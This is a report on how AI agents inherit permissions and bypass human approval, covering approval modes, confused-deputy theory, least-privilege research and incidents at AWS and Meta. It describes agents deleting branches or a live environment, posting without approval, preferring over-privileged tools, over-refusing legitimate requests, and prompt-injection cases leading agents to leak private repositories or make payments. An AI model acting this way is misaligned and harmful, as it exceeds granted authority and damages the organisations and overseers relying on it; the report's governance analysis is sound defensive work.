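# AI agents that inherit permissions and act without human approval: the governance risks

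## How an AI agent gets its permissions and where a person can approve its actions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools to run commands, read files or send messages, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent acts directly, so it needs access rights to work inside an organisation's systems. It often uses rights that a person or an existing account already holds, called inherited permissions, instead of being issued its own. A separate setting determines whether a person approves what the agent does with those rights.

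A small mishap shows how an agent's permissions and human approval interact. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes it from an internal log of agent mistakes at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and Claude Code, a programming agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a body of code, and engineers keep them both on their own machines and on a shared server that also holds their colleagues' branches. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a name pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. There was no attacker, and every system involved worked as its owners had set it up to.

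### One tool call from start to finish

The model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces a tool call, which is a request that the software around it carry out one action. Here the action is a command for Git, the program that manages the branches: `git push origin --delete`, followed by the branch names. ("Origin" is the usual name for the copy on the server. Git deletes a branch there with a variant of the same command that uploads work, which will matter below.)

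The surrounding software then checks the call against its rules. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, it first checks the deny rules, which block any matching call whatever else the user has set. It then applies the permission mode, a general setting for the session, and after that the allow rules, which let a class of actions run without asking. The call goes to a person, or to a program standing in for one, only if none of these has settled it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the same sequence as a general pattern, the "approval gate".

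If the call passes, the software runs the command with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to another system who is asking and what they may do. On an engineer's laptop, Git typically uses a token the engineer has already stored there, so the token doesn't have to be passed to the model.

The server, such as GitHub, checks that the token is valid and that the account behind it may delete branches in this repository. Ideally, it would check whether this agent may take this action on behalf of this person at this time, a question set out by South (2025) in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. When the agent uses the engineer's own token, GitHub can check only whether the engineer may delete the branch, and because the engineer may, GitHub deletes it. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that sets internet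 standards, would have the agent authenticate as itself and pass along the user's identity, so that both the access decision and the audit trail take that identity into account.

Last, the server writes an entry in its audit log, the record of who did what. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists fields for the account that acted, the token and its scope, the client program, and whether the actor was an agent. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each entry for Copilot, GitHub's own agent, includes the agent flag and the name of the person who started the work, as well as a session number if the event came from an agent session. GitHub has far less information about an agent on a laptop that borrows an engineer's token, because the engineer would send the same token when typing the command by hand. South finds that services often log the two indistinguishably.

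A tool call passes two checks. One is the approval setting, which the engineer usually controls on their own machine, and the other is the access rights, which an administrator controls on the server. The server cannot check whether anyone approved the command it receives.

### Three ways an agent comes by access

The simplest way to give an agent permissions is to run it as the user. A program that the engineer starts can reach whatever the engineer's session can reach. *Shadow AI Agents*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists code repositories, cloud credentials, internal tokens, local files and open browser sessions, and adds that the total often exceeds what employees realise they have granted. Alternatively, the agent can receive a token that represents the user's delegated authority. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes how the agent exchanges this token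 and then acts with the user's permissions. Either way, the agent in the example can delete any branch that the engineer can, including colleagues' branches. A delegated token improves the record because, as South explains, it can name the agent as well as the user.

Other agents run under a service account, an account made for software rather than a person. Suppose the tidying agent runs every night under an account that the build system and a backup script also use. That account needs rights over every repository that any of the three programs uses, so the agent gets all those rights. When a branch disappears, the log shows only the account, and someone has to work out which program deleted it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that attackers can steal keys that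 organisations leave unchanged for long periods or share among several agents. South thinks the most likely pattern in companies in the near term is an improved service account whose token also records the agent's model, provider and version.

An agent can keep its builder's credential. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for assembling agents, the person who builds an agent (the "maker") can connect it to other services with their personal account. Everyone who uses the agent then acts with the maker's access, and Microsoft permits this by default. Suppose a senior engineer builds an agent this way to tidy up code branches and shares it with the department. A contractor who has no right to delete anything can ask the agent to tidy up, and it will delete branches on the senior engineer's authority. Security researchers call a program that is led into misusing its authority in this way a confused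 deputy. Microsoft warns of this risk, and its authentication guidance suggests using the maker's credentials for low-risk tasks such as fetching a weather forecast.

An administrator can turn off maker credentials, so that each tool call needs a signed-in user. Microsoft warns that agents that run on a schedule or in the background will then fail because they have no credential. These agents can run unattended because they use their maker's credential, so the decision about what access to allow also determines whether a person must be present.

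An agent can have its own permissions instead of inheriting them. Microsoft also lets an agent in its office software have its own user identity, and the agencies behind the joint guidance want every agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys. An organisation could then apply least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the access its task needs, and give the tidying agent rights over one repository. There is no settled way to do this well. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie its identity to that of the human who approves its actions.

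### Where a person can approve, and where nobody does

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen let a person approve actions as the agent worked, 16 let users set the agent's boundaries, and 14 let users write policies for it. Claude Code offers nearly every arrangement, so the branch example can illustrate them.

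According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's manual mode shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one tool call, before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Claude Code would probably list the branches without asking, because that only reads information. It would pause before deleting them and show the engineer the exact command. Saving the branches would then depend on the engineer noticing the word "origin" in that command. Wang and colleagues point out that one request to rework a login module can trigger dozens of prompts, and people pay less attention when they must approve many of them (approval fatigue).

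Approving a whole plan replaces dozens of decisions with one. The agent explores, writes down what it proposes to do, and waits. But the engineer is approving a description, before the agent has written the commands that will carry it out. "Remove branches that nobody has touched for 90 days" sounds reasonable whether or not it includes branches on the server, and only the eventual command will determine which. When approving the plan, the user also chooses the mode for the rest of the session, in which either the engineer reviews each edit by hand after all or software does the checking.

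With an allow rule, a person approves a class of actions in advance, and the agent runs them without a prompt. The effect depends on how broad the class is. A rule that covers only the project's test command is fairly harmless. An engineer tired of confirming uploads might allow every command that begins with `git push`, but that rule would also permit the deletion, because Git deletes server branches with a push command. Anthropic reports that many users set up far broader rules for convenience, including ones that allow any shell command. Claude Code also has a stricter mode for automated pipelines, which refuses everything the user has not approved beforehand. In that mode, the tidying agent's deletion would fail.

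With an automated approver, software (usually another model) allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Anthropic says its version, auto mode, would block the deletion in the example because the request was vague and the action destructive. The engineer can clear such a block in conversation, but only by naming the action and its specific target. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return. Wang and colleagues wrote in the spring that no deployed product trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but that claim quickly became outdated. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and by late November it was the built-in starting point for interactive sessions on every plan. Fixed rules still settle many actions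 before the model evaluates them. In manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode.

Bypass mode removes the prompts and nearly all the checks, so a command from the model to delete the branches runs immediately. Deny rules still apply, and a few catastrophic commands, such as one to erase the user's home directory, still trigger a prompt or are refused. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments without internet access. The internet restriction matters because a container (a walled-off environment on the same machine) protects the laptop's files but not the branches if it holds a working token and can reach the server.

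The remaining option is to let the agent work and review the result. Claude Code has a mode that does this for file changes inside the project, which is suitable because version control keeps the earlier text. The branch deletion would still bring up a prompt. This is justified because a colleague's work may be gone by the time anyone reviews a deletion on the server, and getting it back depends on somebody having kept a copy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human control points at several stages of the same task, with live monitoring and a means of interruption while it runs, mandatory approval for decisions, and auditing and reversal afterwards.

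### What a security team does, and what it has to know

The security team has no direct role in any of these arrangements. It does not approve individual actions, and much of its work is keeping an inventory, reviewing access, monitoring and responding to incidents.

Other controls depend on an inventory of agents. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that without a reliable list, a team cannot tell how many agents are running, which systems they connect to or what data they can reach, and cannot enforce a policy on any of them. The joint guidance asks for a registry of agents, regular comparison of the registry with what is running, and refusal of access to anything missing from it. An agent that runs under an engineer's identity defeats this even if nobody tries to hide it, because the access system checks the engineer's entry, which is correct.

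In an access review, someone periodically confirms that each account still needs its rights. The engineer does need to delete branches now and then, so the reviewer signs off without considering whether a program should be deleting them at night. Monitoring has a similar weakness. Detection tools commonly learn what is normal for an identity and raise an alarm when behavior departs from it. If the engineer and the agent share an identity, the tools learn a blend of both behaviors. In a hypothetical example from the authoring agencies, an attacker takes over a procurement agent's broad rights. The payments go through under a trusted identity, the log entries look legitimate, and detection comes late.

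Borrowed credentials cause the most trouble during an incident, when responders want to stop whatever is deleting branches and find out who started it. If the agent holds an engineer's token, revoking it locks the engineer out too. If the agent uses a shared service account, revoking the key also stops the build system and the backups. If it uses the credential of the person who built it, the logs identify the builder, who may have been on holiday when a contractor typed the request.

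Better records of agent activity exist, which suggests that the lack of visibility isn't inherent to agents. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feed that sends prompts, responses and tool calls to a company's monitoring tools. The feed covers GitHub's own agent, and an administrator has to turn it on.

### Two claims and the evidence for them

One claim is that security teams lose sight of the agents with inherited permissions that they are meant to govern. The Cloud Security Alliance argues strongly that organisations built their discovery methods for applications and devices, and that those methods miss short-lived agents inside code editors and browsers. The other claim is that pressure to remove approval steps weakens oversight. Few dispute that this pressure exists. In *Running auto mode in production*, written for Anthropic, Vorwerck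 (2026) calls human review of every command the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Whether removing that review makes oversight worse is disputed, since an automated approver might catch more than a tired engineer does.

An AI agent's actions can go unreviewed beforehand, be hard to trace afterwards, or both. For example, an engineer can read every prompt carefully while the security team doesn't know the agent exists, and a team can have a perfect log of actions that nobody approved.

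The evidence comes from very different kinds of sources. Access-control theory can show that inherited rights exceed what a task needs, but not how often harm follows. Incident reports document harm only in cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Surveys rely on what security staff can see, and staff may not know about all the agents they have. The evidence on approval includes usage records, which count what users allow, and interviews in which users explain why. Experimenters have also planted dangerous actions among harmless ones to see how many a human reviewer catches, and developers have run comparable tests on automated approvers. Official guidance shows what governments want from organisations, but not whether they comply.

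## Theory: why inherited access exceeds what a task needs

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder drew up eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, least privilege, limits a program to the access its task needs. Their main reason for it was that a program can do damage only with the rights it has. They added that when someone misuses a right, investigators have fewer programs to check if only a few hold it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) still treats their list as the standard reference for secure design.

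An agent with inherited permissions rarely meets this rule. An administrator granted those permissions for everything a person does in a job, or everything several programs do under one account, but the agent is carrying out a single task. A different problem, known long before language models, arises when the agent serves people who have fewer permissions than it does.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

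In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into code a machine can run. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler record this in a statistics file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

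The compiler could also write debugging output to a file the user chose. Tymshare kept its billing records in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want it there. It could refuse the name BILL, but other files were also sensitive, and a programmer would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between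 its own authority and the user's, but some applications turned out to need more than two authorities.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, which it could not keep separate. The compiler was supposed to use its own licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which to apply. The code for the debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler the licence. Reading that code would not reveal the change.

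*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the story to four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. None of them requires malice. All four hold when the contractor's innocent request leads the senior engineer's agent to delete branches.

The licence was ambient authority, which a program has because of where it runs or whose account it runs under. It applies to every request the program makes, without the program having to specify it. *Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas lecture, attributes the loss of the billing file to "too much ambient authority". Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, finds ambient authority around cloud-hosted agents too, in the form of keys stored in the environment where commands run, network access to internal services, and the right to execute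 programs. Any command the agent runs can use these, whether it came from the user's request or from a sentence in a file the agent read.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use one supplied by the user for the debugging output. The user could not supply one for BILL. This worked well for a compiler because its programmers knew which instruction wrote which file and could attach the right authority to each.

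An agent has no such fixed instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that hold an operator's credentials, act for users and read untrusted content, with all of it mixed in one context and a probabilistic model choosing the next step. The misleading request can also arrive inside an email or document, an attack called prompt injection, so the attacker need not be a user of the agent.

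### Counting the excess

An agent can have more access than its task needs or more access than its user has, and these two problems are easiest to separate with sets. A permission here is one operation on one resource, such as deleting branches in a particular repository. Let P(u) be the set of permissions the user has, P(a) the set held by the account the agent runs under, and T the set the task needs.

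Suppose a department has ten repositories and three operations: reading, uploading code and deleting branches. A senior engineer may do all three in every repository, so P(u) contains 30 permissions. The engineer asks an agent to delete old branches in one repository. The agent needs to read that repository and delete branches in it, so T contains two permissions. If the agent runs as the engineer, the excess is P(u) minus T, which is 28 permissions. Of these, 27 apply to the other nine repositories, and the last allows the agent to upload code to the repository it is working on.

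Now suppose the engineer shares the agent with the department and leaves their own credential in it, as Copilot Studio allows by default. A contractor has permission to read four repositories and upload code to one of them, five permissions in all. The agent's account still has 30, so P(a) minus P(u) is 25 permissions that the contractor lacks but can use by asking the agent. Goel describes this arrangement in enterprise agents that run under a company-wide credential, and points out that an attacker who takes over one user's account gets the same extra access.

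The remedy is to allow only what lies in all three sets, written P(u) ∩ P(a) ∩ T. Suppose the contractor asks the agent to tidy the repository to which they can upload code:

| Permissions | Engineer runs the agent | Contractor uses the engineer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own, P(u) | 30 | 5 |
| The agent's account, P(a) | 30 | 30 |
| Needed for the task, T | 2 | 2 |
| The user's, but not needed, P(u) − T | 28 | 4 |
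| The agent's, but not the user's, P(a) − P(u) | 0 | 25 |
| In all three sets, P(u) ∩ P(a) ∩ T | 2 | 1 |

The contractor's only remaining permission is to read the repository. The agent can list the old branches but rightly fails to complete the task, because it has to stop until someone with permission to delete them takes over.

Each set limits the agent in a different way. Without T, the engineer's agent keeps all 30 permissions. Without P(u), the contractor can delete branches through the agent. P(a) lets an organisation allow an agent to do less than its users can, for instance by giving it an account that cannot delete anything, no matter who asks.

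The formula can be too strict, as in the case of Hardy's compiler. Users had no right to write to the statistics file, so the intersection would have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, which was a legitimate part of its work. It would also block a payroll agent that tells managers the average salary in their department, because the agent must read individual salaries that the managers may not see. The intersection suits actions an agent takes on a user's behalf, but an agent with duties of its own needs a separate, narrow right for each one.

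It can also be too loose, because permissions are often coarser than tasks. Many services let software act for a user through OAuth, a standard in which the user grants named scopes of access. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent call a transfer function but cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. A newer extension to the standard can carry such details, but each call then needs its own authorisation, which comes close to asking the user to confirm every step. Similarly, permission to delete branches in a repository covers colleagues' branches as well as the engineer's own, so even an agent with exactly the two permissions in the example could delete the wrong branch.

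### Access that nobody was using

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) examines excess access in the software that connects agents to GitHub. If the user signs in with an older type of token that covers whole repositories, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. The tools work on every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools, with access to that repository. Security researchers had already reported an attack that exploited this excess access, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this.

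Large amounts of excess access were common before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a 2022 study that judged 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. These workflows are automated jobs that build and test code, so the 99.8% figure doesn't cover AI agents or people. Parkinson and colleagues say that excess access persists because its holders never use most of it.

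Excess access can do serious harm even before an agent is able to use it. Someone who steals an employee's password gets all the employee's rights, including the forgotten ones, and ransomware running under that account can encrypt every shared folder the account can write to. Unused access causes its holder no trouble day to day, which explains why it persists, but it can make a rare break-in far worse.

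The part about agents is more convincing, and the GitHub workflows help to show why. A workflow with write permission whose code only runs tests will never write anything unless someone changes the code. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so it could use a permission that its user has ignored for years to complete the task.

Tests suggest that agents use more access than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) let agents choose between a tool that was sufficient for the job and a more powerful one. They often picked the more powerful tool, especially after a temporary failure. Parkinson and colleagues, citing that work, report that 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. By contrast, an employee whose usual tool times out may not remember an administrator right they have never used, and may just try again later.

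Telling the agent which tools are powerful helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. Showing each tool's privilege cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the agent mainly tried the standard tools first and then used the powerful one. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the strongest configuration, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. That still leaves far too many failures for an organisation to rely on the agent to avoid powerful tools instead of removing its access to them.

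### Leaving the agent to judge what the user may do

A server can apply the user's permissions, P(u), only if it can identify the user. When a shared agent presents only its own credential, the server checks the agent's permissions, P(a). The agent must then enforce any further limit itself by working out whether the user is allowed to have it carry out the action.

A list of permissions may not settle that. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that the same command to delete a file can be a legitimate clean-up or an attack, depending on who asked and why. They set out what a perfect check would require, including which input caused the action and where it came from, but concede that perfect implementations may not exist. P(u) can also change with the facts of a case. For example, an accounts clerk may be allowed to pay a new supplier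 only after a colleague has verified the supplier's bank details.

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested whether agents can handle such conditions. They built 100 office tasks, each in two versions that differ in a fact stored in the company's records. The user is entitled to what they ask for in only one version. An agent passes only if it completes the permitted request and does no harm in the forbidden one, so agents that refuse everything and agents that obey everything both fail.

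The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs. Most violations happened before the agent reached a decision. Reading records too early accounted for 78.3% of all violations, while wrong decisions after gathering enough evidence made up 9.3%. In the payment task, for example, an agent might open the supplier's confidential bank record while still checking whether anyone had verified the supplier, and then correctly refuse to pay. A log of payments would not show that the agent had opened the record too early.

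Models also differed in how they failed. Two configurations of Google's Gemini 4 opened protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases. Two configurations of OpenAI's GPT 6.2 rarely did so, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests. If an organisation chose a model on its safety score alone, its staff could soon want to work around the agent's refusals.

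Zhao and Lin made these tasks deliberately hard, using earlier model runs to decide which to keep, so 59.8% isn't an estimate of how agents perform in an ordinary office. In a follow-up experiment on 12 tasks from a separate set, they told four models which checks to make, but not the results. The models' success rates, which had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%, all rose to at least 97.2%. The models could apply the rules once they knew which ones mattered. In practice, someone in the organisation would have to write those rules down for each kind of request, which is much of the work access control already involves.

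### When one agent passes work to another

A single request may pass through several agents. The user asks an orchestrator, which divides up the work and passes part of it to a specialised sub-agent, and the sub-agent calls a tool. Tallam extends the intersection along the whole chain, so the last agent may do only what both it and everyone before it are allowed to do. Suppose the engineer with 30 permissions lets an orchestrator read all ten repositories, and the orchestrator passes a job to a sub-agent whose account can read and upload code in three. The sub-agent should only be able to read those three repositories.

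A limit on an orchestrator would mean little if it could pass the forbidden part of a job to an agent without that limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how this might happen. A user allows an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator, which has no authority to make payments, forwards the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request and makes the payment.

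This can happen without the finance agent malfunctioning. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that current models comply with whatever their safety filters and instructions do not forbid. In a long chain, each agent can therefore pass on a mistaken or harmful request without questioning it. The paper recommends that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person, which would add another kind of approval step. Its argument is conceptual, and it doesn't measure how often such requests travel down a chain. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) notes a precedent on phones, where researchers showed in 2011 that one Android app could lend its permissions to another in this way.

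A delegated token can name the agent as well as the user, and the same technology can list every agent through which a request has passed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording this chain is different from narrowing the permissions passed along it. The payment service could receive a complete list of the agents and still accept a credential with full payment rights. The list would help an investigator, but only after the money had been sent.

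Some credentials do enforce narrowing. With a macaroon, a type of token that Tallam regards as the closest ancestor of this approach, any holder can add a restriction before passing the token on, but nobody can remove one. An orchestrator could add "read only" and "this inbox only", and the finance agent could not use the resulting token to make payments. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the cryptography prevents the permissions from growing, but a model may be choosing which restrictions to add. If the model starts with too broad a scope, the token will still carry the excess permissions.

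Narrowing each agent's permissions also doesn't control their combined effect. In Wei and Xiong's example, a user wants one purchase, but two agents are each allowed to make one, so together they make two. Tallam describes an agent that reads a confidential document and later sends a message outside the company. Each action may be permitted, but together they can leak the document. To catch this, a system must track what the agent has already done, but most authorisation software checks each request separately.

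Chains of agents that cross company boundaries are harder still to control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, observes that an organisation controls the whole system only while it governs every agent in it. A company can restrict the credential it gives a supplier's agent, but it cannot directly restrict what that agent does with the supplier's own access.

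### What inheritance has in its favour

An agent that inherits the current user's permissions avoids the confused deputy problem, which arises when a shared agent has more access than its users. When an agent runs as the contractor, P(a) equals P(u), so the contractor cannot gain extra access through it. The agent cannot delete branches, because the contractor cannot. The agent still has the permissions that the task does not need, P(u) minus T.

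Inheriting permissions also saves a great deal of work. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that listing every action an agent might take is infeasible, and that organisations should reuse the rules they already have. An employee's assistant could inherit the employee's access to documents without anyone writing the company's document policy a second time. The rules would also stay current, because if the employee left a project and lost access to its files, the assistant would lose access as well.

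But the design that Ibrahim and Li propose gives the agent only part of the user's access. In their example, Bob delegates authority to an agent for one hour, within the engineering department's area. The agent can open an engineering folder because Bob may view that folder and it lies in that area. Bob's permissions set the upper limit on the agent's access, and the limits on time and area bring that access closer to T. The design is a good argument for reusing existing rules, but it does little to justify giving an agent all of its user's access all the time.

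### Why T is hard to write down

The stronger defence of broad access is that nobody knows exactly what a task will need. An organisation's access systems record P(u) and P(a), but T must be inferred from an instruction such as "clean up old branches". Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about programs whose behaviour had been specified, whereas Wei and Xiong argue that an agent's needs depend on a plan it hasn't yet chosen when it receives its permissions. Zhou and Zhang add that the agent may not discover that it needs a file or tool until it sees its first results.

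An agent's choice of plan can matter more than how closely its permissions match that plan. Suppose a user wants a report written from approved records, and the agent could either process them on the company's own machines or send them to an outside analysis service. If it chooses the outside service, an administrator could satisfy least privilege by granting exactly the permissions that plan requires. But as Wei and Xiong point out, the records would still have left the company unnecessarily, because processing them internally would not have required disclosing them.

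Even a fixed task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the tables in which Microsoft and Google list what each of their permissions allows. To read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program can use either a permission covering 286 operations across 10 services, some of which change data, or a read-only permission covering 565 operations across 27 services. Neither permission includes all the operations in the other. An administrator worried about damage would choose the read-only permission, while one worried about leaks might prefer the permission that covers fewer operations.

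Xu found this kind of tie in 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory data, and in 3.2% of tasks built around Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' permission tables, so the percentages reflect how permissions are organised, not how often a working agent encounters such ties. The difference between the companies suggests that finer permissions make ties rarer. For the ties that remain, Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

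Overestimating T leaves the agent with excess access. Underestimating it makes the agent stop and ask for more, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa expect users to approve broad increases just to get on with their work. Tight permissions can therefore produce the repeated prompts that make people less careful about what they approve. If a company narrows its agents' access without considering this, its staff may restore that access by approving the agents' requests.

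They propose letting T grow and shrink during the task. An agent would start with a small baseline and request further permissions for limited periods, within bounds set by its owner. Each request would use part of a budget, and more powerful permissions would use more of it. In their example, an agent repairing a failed software build first gets permission to read the code. It requests write access after six minutes, once it knows what is wrong, and gives it back six minutes later. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have kept write access open more than three times as long. Regardless of the budget, a firm ceiling would forbid dangerous combinations, such as reading private data, taking in untrusted content and writing to a public place in the same session.

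The proposal is appealing because it doesn't depend on guessing T correctly at the outset. But it is untested. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and they leave open whether agents would respond sensibly to the costs. Its guarantees also assume that the agent can act only through the system that issues the loans. A GitHub token stored on an engineer's laptop would break that assumption.

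### From excess access to actual harm

The sets describe what an agent could do, but not how likely it is to do it. Estimating the expected number of accidents from 28 excess permissions would require knowing how often agents act outside the task, how often those actions cause damage, and how often someone catches them in time. The number of excess permissions is also a poor guide to danger, because 27 rights to read public documentation may matter less than one right to delete a customer database.

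Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations examine both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects remained possible. Theory is well suited to identifying the possible effects, because an organisation can establish them without waiting for an accident. If a token cannot delete branches, no prompt injection or misunderstanding will let an agent use it to delete them. Organisations therefore have good reason to remove excess access even where it has not yet caused harm, provided that the protection justifies the work and the extra prompts.

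Laboratory tests show that agents sometimes use access they don't need, which theory alone could not establish. Goel ran a small agent built on GPT-5.1, now an old model, ten times in each of four risky situations before adding any defences. In 40% of runs, the agent used a general command line when simple file tools would have been enough. In two situations involving exposed secrets, it behaved unsafely every time. These rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because Goel designed the situations to bring out the risks and ran each one only ten times.

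The theory predicts that harm from inherited access will involve a valid credential, an access system working as its owners configured it, and an action outside what the user asked for or was entitled to do. Investigators can look for that pattern in real cases, including an outage at Amazon Web Services, and compare those cases with accidents in which the agent had only the access it needed and still used it badly.

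## Incident reports: what happened when agents used inherited access

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours after engineers let an AI agent make changes to a live system. The agent was Kiro, a programming tool that Amazon also sells. The outage became one of the most widely reported cases of an agent doing damage with an employee's access, but Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame.

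### The outage at Amazon Web Services

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of their account, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro concluded that the best way to make the changes was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud resources that the service ran on. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, which AWS would normally require.

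In a public statement, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that someone takes on to do a job). A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The company also stressed that the outage was small. It affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the outage.

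The two accounts of the December outage hardly conflict on the facts. The employees say the agent had its operator's permissions, and Amazon says those permissions were too broad. Together, the accounts describe a failure of inherited access. They differ mostly on what to call the cause. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or an engineer typing commands by hand, could have done the same thing. The role did permit that, but Amazon's argument leaves open whether an engineer would have chosen to delete a live environment, which is what alarmed the employees.

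Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. That doesn't establish what happened in December, because the engineer could have turned the prompts off or seen one and approved the deletion. One senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was approving each step. But the employee was describing two outages at once, so the remark is weak evidence about either.

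Accidents like this one can have three causes: too much access, no approval, and poor judgement by the model. With a narrower role, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, whatever it concluded. A second engineer might have stopped the deletion if they had seen the actual plan and understood what it would take down. If the employees describe the model's choice correctly, a better choice would also have avoided the outage, but Amazon neither confirms nor denies their account in its statements. All three causes probably contributed, but excess access is the only one that both Amazon and the employees accept.

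Afterwards AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access (access to the live systems that customers use). The Decoder argued that these measures fit poorly with the claim of user error. That seems a little unfair, since companies also add second reviews after ordinary human mistakes. Still, if a misconfigured role had been the whole problem, correcting it would have been enough, yet AWS also brought in a second person. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. A colleague who approves an engineer's access may never see the commands that an agent later runs with it.

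The accounts conflict over a second outage, which employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon was therefore disputing which part of the company had the outage, and its denial did not address the employees' account of the tool's role.

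### Meta: bad advice that a person carried out

Restricting the agent's access would have helped much less at Meta, where a person took the damaging step. In March 2026 an engineer there asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, found that the agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer was meant only for the engineer. An employee followed the agent's incorrect advice, and for almost two hours Meta staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

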